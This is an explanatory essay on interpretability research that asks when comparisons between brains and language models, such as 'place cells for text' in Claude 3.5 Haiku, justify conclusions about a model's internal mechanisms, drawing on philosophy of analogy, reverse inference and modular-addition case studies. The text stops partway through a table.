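# When a brain analogy licenses a conclusion about what a language model is doing internally

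## Brains, language models and the comparison between them

"The model has place cells for text" is a typical sentence from current research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Place cells are neurons in mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. The sentence is shorthand for a result about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the model's internal components become active when a line of text has reached a certain length.

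The sentence can be read in at least three ways. On the weakest reading, something inside the model is active over a limited range of line positions, as a place cell is active over a limited range of places. A stronger reading adds that the model uses this activity to determine where the line should end, much as a mouse is thought to use its place cells to find its way. The strongest reading is that the model and the mouse work out position by the same steps. One can accept the first reading and reject the other two, and the sentence doesn't show which one its writer meant. Gurnee and colleagues were more careful, calling the model's representations similar to the mouse's neurons in some ways and unique to language models in others. The word "plans" is ambiguous in the same way in "The model plans its rhyme", which shortens a claim that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made about the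 same system in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

A brain analogy claims a likeness between something inside a model and something in a brain, and a writer uses it to say what the model's part does. The likeness can hold at one level of description and fail at another. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three such levels, which *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds by a particular method, such as working through decimal digits from the right and carrying. At the implementational level, it consists of gears or silicon circuits. Two registers can agree on every sum while using entirely different methods and hardware. Arguments about what a model is doing internally are mostly about the algorithmic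 level, which is the hardest to observe from outside.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A program then uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each run from input to scores is called a forward pass. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a single forward pass gives "Austin" the highest score.

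Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. At the bottom of the model, this vector holds little more than a code for the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each of which reads from the vector and adds something to it. At the top, a fixed matrix turns the vector at the last position into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose vocabulary later researchers adopted, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate. A component "reads" from the vector by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its result back.

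Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer $\ell$ on the residual stream $h$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any height is the original token code plus the sum of everything the layers below contributed. That is convenient for anyone who wants to know which component contributed what.

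The attention part consists of attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention heads move information from one token to another. In the Dallas example, the score for "Austin" is computed at the last position, the word "is", so attention heads must have carried information about Dallas and capitals there. The term "attention" comes from psychology, but here it refers to this weighted sum.

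The MLP part processes each position separately. It contains artificial neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Each neuron outputs one number. Researchers call all such intermediate numbers, including those in the residual stream, the model's activations.

Nobody sets a language model's parameters by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how engineers start with random values for the billions of parameters and set the model to predict the next word in snippets of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. The engineers therefore know the training procedure in full but rather little about the model it produces.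 People try to fill this gap with comparisons to brains.

### Neurons, populations and lesions

A biological neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre to other neurons. To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter varies one thing, such as the angle of a bar on a screen or the place where an animal stands, and counts the spikes at each value. A plot of these counts is the neuron's tuning curve. A neuron whose curve has a narrow peak at 45 degrees is "tuned" to bars at that angle.

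Neuroscientists have long studied populations of neurons as well as single cells, because the joint pattern of activity can carry information that no single neuron carries. Even a complete map of the cells doesn't explain much by itself. Researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans*, but He et al. point out that the map was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

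Researchers also get evidence from lesions, which are losses of brain tissue through illness, injury or experiment. They look at what the patient or animal can no longer do. The mapping of language in the human brain goes back to Paul Broca's lesion studies in 1861.

Calling part of a language model a "neuron" is itself a brain analogy, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it has done harm. Biological neurons are real objects that one can measure and manipulate, so early researchers assumed that single positions in a model's vectors must each mean something too. The paper adds that a single number cannot model a spike, and that it can take 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron. The complaint about single positions is fair. Lindsey and colleagues likewise report that a typical artificial neuron performs many seemingly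 unrelated functions. But Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that neurons in the brain also respond to mixed content to some degree, so the two kinds of neuron may be more alike in this respect than the complaint suggests. The figure of 1,000 shows that an artificial neuron is much simpler than a biological one, but it leaves open whether a large group of simple units could do the job of a smaller group of complicated ones.

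### The researchers' tools

A researcher with access to a model can record every activation for any input. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron.

- A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to something a person can describe, such as the state of Texas.
- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some piece of information, such as the number of characters so far in a line, from the activations.
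- Ablation removes an activation.
- Patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation.

Ablation, patching and steering are all interventions, in which the researcher deliberately changes something inside the model and observes the effects. Using the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had identified with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

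Several of these tools closely resemble methods in neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probing with a linear classifier as essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which decodes information from brain scans. Tosato and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies, and the artificial activation of features to electrical stimulation of the brain. These shared methods partly explain why language model researchers borrow neuroscience terms so readily. For example, a plot of a feature's activity against line length looks like a tuning curve, and Gurnee and colleagues call it one.

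### Illustration, hypothesis, inference

People use brain analogies for three purposes, and one way to tell them apart is to remove the analogy from the argument and see what is left.

Sometimes a brain analogy serves only as an illustration, explaining a finding that researchers have already made by other means. For example, Lindsey and colleagues trace how features influence one another on a given prompt and draw the result as a graph, which they liken to the "wiring diagram" that neuroscientists make of a brain. Removing the comparison would not change the graph's nodes and arrows or the evidence for them.

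The same paper also makes a comparison with biology more broadly. The researchers suggest that features may be the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. In a note, they add that this "shouldn't be taken too literally", because cells are well-defined while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies four different things called features: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary (a large set of directions that a second network extracts from the model's activations), and a node in a circuit. A biologist can count the cells in a piece of tissue, but the number of features in a dictionary depends on the size the researchers gave it. For the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues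 used a dictionary with 30 million features and Gurnee and colleagues used one with 10 million. The analogy therefore doesn't support the conclusion that features have definite boundaries as cells do, since the researchers who proposed it disclaim that part of the comparison.

A brain analogy can also supply a hypothesis, which helps researchers choose which experiment to run. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and that a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. This shared information is what a person can report and reason with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, starts from that theory. The researchers searched a model for internal representations that dispose it to say particular words, then tested whether the same representations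 also carry its unspoken reasoning. The theory motivated the experiment, but the result depends on the measurements, which could have contradicted the hypothesis.

When a brain analogy is used to infer something about a model, the likeness itself has to support the conclusion. In one experiment in the workspace study, the Anthropic team told a model to copy out a sentence while not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The name appeared among the model's internal representations anyway, and in 82 per cent of trials so did the word "damn". In a person, an inward "damn" would suggest that they had noticed a lapse. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had proposed looking for a machine counterpart of human error-monitoring, and they count this result as something similar.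 But inferring the process from the word relies on what the word would indicate in a person. The Anthropic team calls its own reading tentative, since it has not shown that the word results from the failure and not simply from the instruction. Without the human case, the evidence is only that the word appears under one kind of instruction, which several explanations would fit.

The place-cell sentence could serve any of these purposes. It is an illustration when it is used only to explain measurements. Someone who concludes from it that the model must navigate its text as a mouse navigates a maze is using it as an inference, though the wording may be the same.

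### Where a transformer and a brain differ

Four differences come up repeatedly when researchers dispute these comparisons.

Brain regions send signals back to the regions that feed them, so a pattern of activity can sustain itself for a while. A standard transformer has no such recurrence within a forward pass, because information goes through a fixed stack of layers once. Dehaene and colleagues call this a key difference, although they allow that the sequence of layers might serve some of the function that time serves in a brain. The Anthropic team notes that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as it has layers. Beyond that, the model can extend its computation only by producing tokens and taking them in again as input. This difference does not hold for every transformer, since some do loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two: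 Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, which repeats a block of four layers (sixteen times in the paper's tests).

Language models and people also differ in how they remember the recent past. Attention heads can fetch the representation of any earlier token in the context without loss, provided that a lower layer computed it. Human working memory holds a few items and loses them within seconds. So when someone says that a model "keeps a word in mind" across a sentence, a head may be looking the word up again when it is needed, with nothing maintained from one token to the next. Some neuroscientists believe that people can also store an item without continuous neural activity, through temporary changes to the connections between neurons. That would narrow the difference but not remove it.

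A language model learns by changing its parameters during training. An algorithm called backpropagation computes, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the error. Whether brains do anything equivalent is an open question in neuroscience. The timing of learning also differs. Tosato and colleagues contrast the brain's continual, incremental learning over a lifetime with training runs that pass over enormous collections of text. After training, an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's parameters. Dehaene and colleagues raise this point when they describe the model as lacking episodic memory, the kind that stores particular past events.

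Finally, a language model has no body. People learn words while they see, move and feel things, and Tosato and colleagues doubt that text alone can supply the full meaning words gain this way. Many models now take in images too, and some control robots, so the contrast is weaker than it was for systems trained only on text. It still matters for the sentence about place cells, because a mouse changes its position by running, while the model's "position" is a count of characters that changes when another token arrives.

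## The argument from resemblance, premise by premise

To get from "the model has place cells" to "the model uses them to tell where it is in the line", a reader needs an argument. In general form, for a brain mechanism B and a part M of a language model, it goes like this:

1. B performs function F.
2. M resembles B in respect R.
3. R is what enables B to perform F.
4. No known difference between the model and the brain defeats the transfer.
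5. So M probably performs F.

In the place-cell case, B is a mouse's place cells and F is keeping track of position. M is the line-length features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and R is being active over a limited range of positions. The conclusion is that these features keep track of the model's position in the line. Other evidence could establish this even if the argument from the mouse is poor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of such arguments. A source (here, the brain) resembles a target (the model) in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. Nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling which arguments of this form are good, and bad ones are easy to construct. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to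 swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to exclude arguments like this one.

Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) sorts the comparison using terms from an earlier book by John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source that nobody has yet checked for in the target. An analogical argument takes a feature from the neutral analogy and predicts that the target has it. With place cells, activity over a limited range belongs to the positive analogy, and the mouse's running belongs to the negative analogy. Whether later layers of the model use this activity belongs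 to the neutral analogy until someone does the experiment, after which the mouse is no longer needed as evidence on that point.

### What the brain part does

Premise 1, that B performs F, is often not settled neuroscience. The evidence may show only that B is active during F, which would also happen if B did something else that usually accompanies F.

*When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) recounts how this happened with the anterior cingulate cortex. Early experiments found that activity in this region varied with how much cognitive conflict a task involved. Many papers then treated activity there as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that the region also becomes active when people make more physical or mental effort, even without conflict.

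*On Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2020) illustrates the underlying mistake with an imaginary brain region that is active whenever a person feels fear. People tend to conclude that anyone whose region is active must be afraid, and that the region processes fear. If the sound of a child laughing also activates the region, the first conclusion is false and the second needs other support, though fear still activates the region. The amygdala is a real example. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a primer on a brain-imaging method, notes that fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention.

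If B has several functions, a likeness to B supports several conclusions about M and gives no reason to choose one of them. Someone who found a component "like the anterior cingulate" in a language model could call it a conflict detector or an effort signal with equal justification, and their choice would depend on which neuroscience papers they had read.

### Which likenesses matter

Premise 2, that M resembles B in respect R, depends heavily on how one describes M and B. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that they agree in any further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this proportion changes with how one counts properties. "Narrow tuning curves that together cover the whole range", for example, could count as one likeness or as three. It also objects that nobody picks the properties at random, since people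 who favour an analogy list likenesses and critics list differences. A researcher searching for a particular tuning curve may well find some features that have it by chance, because a feature dictionary can contain millions of features.

Even a striking and accurately described likeness may have nothing to do with F. Hesse therefore distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between source and target, from vertical relations, which hold among the features within each. Premise 2 concerns a horizontal relation, while premise 3, that R is what enables B to perform F, concerns a vertical one. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal.

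That requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as the colour of the light and the crooked path. Since metal points attract the fluid, Franklin predicted that they would attract lightning. He knew that the twelve properties went together with attraction to metal points in the fluid, but he knew of no causal link between them. Meperidine is an even clearer case. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that this new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that meperidine would share morphine's narcotic effects, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller. The curled tail was a good sign of a painkiller even though it doesn't itself relieve pain. So one can weaken premise 3 to say that R is a reliable sign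 of F, provided there is evidence that it is reliable.

Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) proposes that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalised. The Stanford Encyclopedia breaks this down into two conditions. The first, "prior association", requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the feature to be transferred. This connection may be causal, but it may also be a correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, "potential for generalisation", requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

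For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this guess, Bartha would list what the proof for rectangles uses and check whether any of it is known to be missing in three dimensions. Counting likenesses between rectangles and boxes would not help judge it. For a brain analogy, the equivalent is to take the best explanation of how B performs F and list what it uses. If neuroscientists have no such explanation, the argument fails Bartha's test regardless of what is found in the model.

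Bartha defends analogy only as a way to show that a hypothesis has what philosophers call prima facie plausibility, which means that it is worth investigating, not that it is probably true. In the terms used earlier for brain analogies, an analogy that passes the test licenses a hypothesis, whereas step 5 of the argument is an inference. Franklin seems to have seen the difference, because his list of likenesses ends with "Let the experiment be made."

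### Differences, and knowing enough about them

Premise 4 requires only that no *known* difference defeats the transfer, so the less we know, the easier it is to satisfy. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about carrying causal findings from one population to another. Steel uses "simple induction" to mean carrying a finding over unless there is a reason not to. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least.

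Only some known differences defeat the analogy. Hesse held that an analogy fails once the source's essential properties turn out to be missing in the target. Physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, they had to give this up when they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. But which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. A standard transformer's lack of recurrence is a serious difference if F is holding a pattern of activity steady over time, but it hardly matters if F is registering how long a line has become.

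A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and one scientist suggested by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer, so it was less like Antarctica than Mars is today. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for ancient Mars.

When a language model produces a humanlike result, the differences that matter most may be in the process behind it, which we haven't observed. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. One researcher found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did about as well on standard tests as nine-year-old children. Another found that small changes to the questions made its performance much worse. Millière and Buckner argue that a test built around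 human psychology supports a conclusion only if certain assumptions about how the test-taker produces the answers are true. Those assumptions are reasonable for children but need separate support for a language model, even if a later model also passes the altered questions.

Checking premise 4 properly requires knowing how the model works. But anyone who knew that could presumably see whether M performs F without comparing the model to the brain. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle, the problem of showing that the source and the target are alike in the relevant causal respects without already knowing the causal relationship in the target.

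Steel's main example is aflatoxins, a group of compounds that cause cancer in rats. Researchers did not find that effect in mice, so they needed to know whether people are more like rats or mice. Because a trial that exposed people to aflatoxins would be unethical, they compared how the three species metabolize the compounds. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the compounds very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the resulting substance also attached to DNA and led to a particular mutation, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in a dish. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better guide to the effect in humans.

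Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. It avoids the circle because the researcher doesn't need to know the whole causal chain in the target and can compare only the stages where the two chains are most likely to differ, or a late stage at which any earlier difference would show up. That requires some idea of where differences are likely. Khosrowi, in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that the method will help much in econometrics or evidence-based policy. Khosrowi also argues that some strategies econometricians have proposed require so much knowledge of the target that a researcher could work out the effect from the target alone.

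Toxicologists study rats because they can't run the experiment on people, but a researcher with access to a language model can run the experiment on the model itself. The argument from resemblance starts from the brain, even though the brain is harder to observe. Because researchers can study the model directly, the circle is not much of an obstacle here, but the main reason for extrapolating no longer applies either.

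Comparative process tracing is still useful for deciding which stage of a process to examine. If someone claims that a model keeps a word in mind as a person does, the stage to examine is the step from one token to the next, where attention heads could be looking the word up again. An experiment on that stage would be more informative than finding another similarity at the moment the model uses the word.

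Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, another review of Steel's book, observes that the book's central theorem transfers a causal claim, such as that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans too. Even when the extrapolation succeeds, it doesn't establish the mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. Step 5 is likewise limited to the claim that M performs F, which is at Marr's computational level. The claim that the model and the mouse work out position by the same steps needs a further argument.

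### Whether any general argument can do the job

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton argues that it is a mistake to look for a general form of good analogical argument. Each set of conditions that philosophers propose for one fails to fit some cases, so they keep adding conditions and never finish. No principle of similarity guarantees that things that share some properties will share others. If an analogy supports a conclusion, it does so because of a particular fact about the two systems. Norton calls this the fact of analogy, and says that scientists discover it by investigation.

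Norton's best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the bright part. On earth, mountain peaks catch the sun before the plains do, so Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains, and calculated that the highest was about four miles high. Norton argues that this conclusion depends on one fact, that the dark shapes on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, rather than on the moon's likeness to the earth. Given that fact, the rest of the argument is geometry. The earth is only a convenient example, and a head turning in lantern light, with the tip of the nose lit first, would have worked as well.

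On this view, a brain analogy supports a conclusion about a model only when someone has established a fact that applies to both, such as that each determines position by combining many units with limited ranges. Once researchers have established that about the model, the comparison with the mouse brain becomes an illustration that helps people understand the finding.

Norton also describes how engineers tested the Reynolds analogy. A fluid moving through a pipe loses momentum to the walls through friction, and a hot fluid also loses heat to them. According to the analogy, the two losses are proportional, which engineers write as $f/8 = St$, where $f$ measures friction and $St$ measures heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so the analogy would save a lot of work if it held. Engineers tested the equation rather than weighing likenesses and differences, and found that it is a rather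 poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids. Few brain analogies come with anything as definite as an equation, but a researcher can still say which measurement would show that the analogy fails.

Bartha (2020), replying to Norton, agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to the positive part of Norton's theory, on the grounds that it works well when the common fact is obvious but badly when the common fact is what people are trying to infer. Comparisons between brains and language models usually have this problem, because the dispute is about whether the two share a mechanism. Norton is persuasive about what would settle such a dispute, but he offers little help in deciding how confident to be before then, and probability theory is more useful for that.

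### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. In brain imaging, researchers usually reason from a mental process to brain activity. For example, they have people do a language task and see that a certain region becomes active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined the reverse inference, from the activity back to the process. One research team saw activity in the striatum when people punished cheats in an economic game, and inferred that punishing is rewarding. Another compared brain activity in rats and concluded that suckling pups is more rewarding than cocaine.

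Poldrack calls this reverse inference. It is not logically valid unless the region is active only when the process occurs, but it can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Write $F$ for the process and $A$ for the activity. Then

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}.$$

$P(F)$ is the prior, the probability one gives to $F$ before seeing the activity. $P(A \mid F)$ is the probability of the activity if the process is occurring, and $P(F \mid A)$ is the probability of the process given the activity. People easily confuse these last two. Poldrack's own illustration swaps the symbols for them, though its arithmetic is right. In the example, it rains on 20 per cent of days, clouds appear on 30 per cent, and every rainy day is cloudy. The probability of clouds given rain is therefore 1, but the probability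 of rain given clouds is only 0.67.

Poldrack then applied the rule to Broca's area, which many researchers associate with language. A database of published imaging results contained 869 comparisons that involved language and 2,353 that did not. A region in Broca's area was active in 166 of the language comparisons (19 per cent) and 199 of the others (8.5 per cent), so activity there is about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives the new odds. If the prior probability of language was 0.5, the activity raises it to 0.69, but a prior of 0.1 rises only to about 0.2.

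By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, so even one of the best-known associations between a brain region and a function provides only weak evidence here. The figure depends on the size of the region chosen. Poldrack got 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. It also depends on the database's categories. "Language" is very broad, and researchers using reverse inference usually want to detect something more specific.

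Some readers concluded that all reverse inference is worthless, a view that Poldrack had not expressed and that *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls too pessimistic. Poldrack recommended choosing tasks already likely to engage the process and combining imaging with behaviour. His example was a study of moral dilemmas by Joshua Greene and colleagues, in which both response times and brain activity pointed to emotion. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) objects even to this example, because the brain regions involved take part in many processes and their activity therefore barely tests the theory.

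Another defence of reverse inference is that the task narrows the possible explanations for brain activity. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (2021) compared physicists' brain activity when they considered ideas that conflict with science and ideas that agree with it. The researchers argue that such a closely matched comparison makes activity a better guide to the process because it removes many of the other reasons for a region to be active. They still call their interpretation a hypothesis. This seems the right way to defend reverse inference, and it works within Poldrack's analysis by making $P(A \mid \text{not } F)$ smaller.

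A brain analogy is weaker than an ordinary reverse inference because it also crosses from one kind of system to another. Poldrack's 8.5 per cent applies to human brains. We can't learn from brain imaging how often place-cell-like activity appears in artificial networks that don't keep track of position, so that has to be measured in the networks themselves.

### An example with numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that M performs F. The researcher then finds that M resembles B. If M performs F, the probability of finding such a resemblance is 0.8. If M doesn't perform F, the probability is 0.6, because networks trained on the same kind of data often develop such patterns for other reasons. Bayes' rule gives

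$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.66} \approx 0.36.$$

The resemblance is what the claim predicts, and the researcher found it, but belief has risen by only six percentage points.

Next, the researcher intervenes on M to see whether the model's output changes as it would if M performed F. The probability of the predicted result is 0.7 if M performs F and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the two results are independent both when M performs F and when it doesn't, the researcher can apply the rule again, starting from 0.36.

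| Evidence | Probability if M performs F | Probability if it doesn't | Belief that M performs F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.30 |
| Resemblance alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Intervention alone | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Resemblance and intervention | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Nearly all the change comes from the intervention, even though its predicted result was less certain under F than the resemblance was.

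The resemblance and the intervention result shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence if a single rival process might produce both. In the extreme case, every model that passed the intervention test without performing F would also show the resemblance. The combined figure would then be 0.83, which is lower than the figure for the intervention alone.

The researcher also risks counting the analogy twice. Bayes' rule applies to new evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the facts behind an analogy are often already known. Some philosophers therefore use analogy to help set the prior, as a reason to take a hypothesis seriously. If the researcher chose a prior of 0.3 over 0.05 because brains do something similar, that prior already reflects the known facts about brains, and only the new measurement on the model can raise the probability further.

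A closer likeness does little to strengthen the argument unless other processes would rarely produce it. Suppose the resemblance were certain to appear whenever M performs F, while its probability without F stayed at 0.6. Belief that M performs F would rise only to 0.42. If instead the probability under F stayed at 0.8 and the probability without F fell to 0.05, the resemblance would raise belief to 0.87 without any intervention. Researchers can estimate how often the resemblance appears without F by running the same comparison on passive controls, which are systems known not to perform F.

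## Whether learning by prediction makes brains and models compute alike

Some arguments for a brain analogy start from how brains and language models learn, before anyone has measured a resemblance. If both learned by solving the same problem, they may have arrived at the same solution. This argument could raise the prior probability of a shared mechanism, provided that systems with the same goal tend to develop the same mechanism.

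### Scott Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander argued along these lines in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), an essay aimed at people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors. He describes a person as the product of nested optimisation processes. Evolution selected genomes for survival and reproduction, but a genome can't contain the vocabulary of a person's native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. On Alexander's account, brains learn mainly by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting their connections in ways that would have improved the prediction. In his comparison, the company that designs a language model takes the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of sensory prediction.

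Evolution and learning by prediction both shape the brain, but neither describes the thoughts that result. Someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, even though evolution shaped their brain. They may have learned to add partly because adding predicted what a teacher would say after "three plus three is", but they are just doing arithmetic and don't feel that they are predicting anything. Alexander argues that a model's internal processes need not look like next-token prediction either, and cites the mechanism Claude uses to decide where to break a line.

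Alexander concludes that the training goal doesn't show that a model "only predicts tokens" in any sense that would exclude thinking. He also concludes that the inside of a model probably looks like "a world-model, the same as yours". A world-model is knowledge of how things behave, such as that tigers pounce, from which predictions follow.

The negative conclusion requires only the premise that a process selected for a result can work by steps that don't refer to that result. The examples of evolution and arithmetic are enough to establish this, even if brains learn nothing by prediction. But the goal of prediction doesn't show that a model thinks, either, because a network could predict its training text well whether it had memorised the text or learned the rules behind it.

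The positive conclusion also requires that brains learn largely by prediction, that tokens and sense-data are similar enough, and that learners with the same goal develop similar internals. Alexander calls the two kinds of prediction a close but not exact analogue and allows that some algorithmic differences might be important. In its strongest form, then, the argument is that brains and models know similar things about the world, which leaves open how they store and use that knowledge.

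### Predictive coding

The theory behind the first of these premises is called predictive coding. In a simple version, brain areas form a hierarchy, and each level predicts the activity of the level below. If $x_l$ is the activity at level $l$ and $W_l$ is the set of connections carrying predictions down to it, the prediction error is

$$e_l = x_l - W_l\,x_{l+1}.$$

The activity changes quickly to reduce the errors at all levels. The connections change more slowly, in proportion to $e_l\,x_{l+1}^{\top}$. The change in each connection therefore depends only on the signals at its two ends, whereas backpropagation carries error information back through the whole network. This is the main reason many neuroscientists find predictive coding more plausible as a theory of how brains learn.

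The match with next-token prediction is looser than the shared word "prediction" implies. In this simple version of the theory, the brain predicts its current input, and the theory has to be extended to cover predicting the next one. There is good evidence that people's brains predict upcoming words, but they could do that even if prediction errors trained only some of their connections. Language models also get further training after learning to predict text, some of it based on people's ratings of their answers.

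Even if brains do learn mainly by prediction, the argument holds only if a shared goal leads to a shared solution. Researchers can test that in small networks, where they can set the goal exactly and examine what training produces.

### The clock and the pizza

On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 3 = 2. This is called modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. They examined two networks closely, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. Both learned to represent the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a dial, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different algorithms to add them.

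The clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. With 12 numbers, each step around the dial is 30 degrees, so 11 is at 330 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, and ordinary attention makes this possible.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. Since 11 is at (0.87, −0.5) and 3 is at (0, 1), their midpoint is (0.43, 0.25), at an angle of 30 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The sum 7 + 7 also equals 2, and its midpoint is at 210 degrees, which doubles to 420 degrees, the same angle as 60. Each answer therefore has two slices of the pizza, on opposite sides of the centre. A network can find the right pair of slices using absolute values, which simple artificial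 neurons compute easily.

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For 10 + 4, the midpoint is at the centre of the circle and has no direction. The midpoint for 9 + 3 is there too, although the answer to that sum is 0. With $p$ numbers on the circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{p}, \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

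The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for the right answer, 2 | Pizza score for the right answer, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

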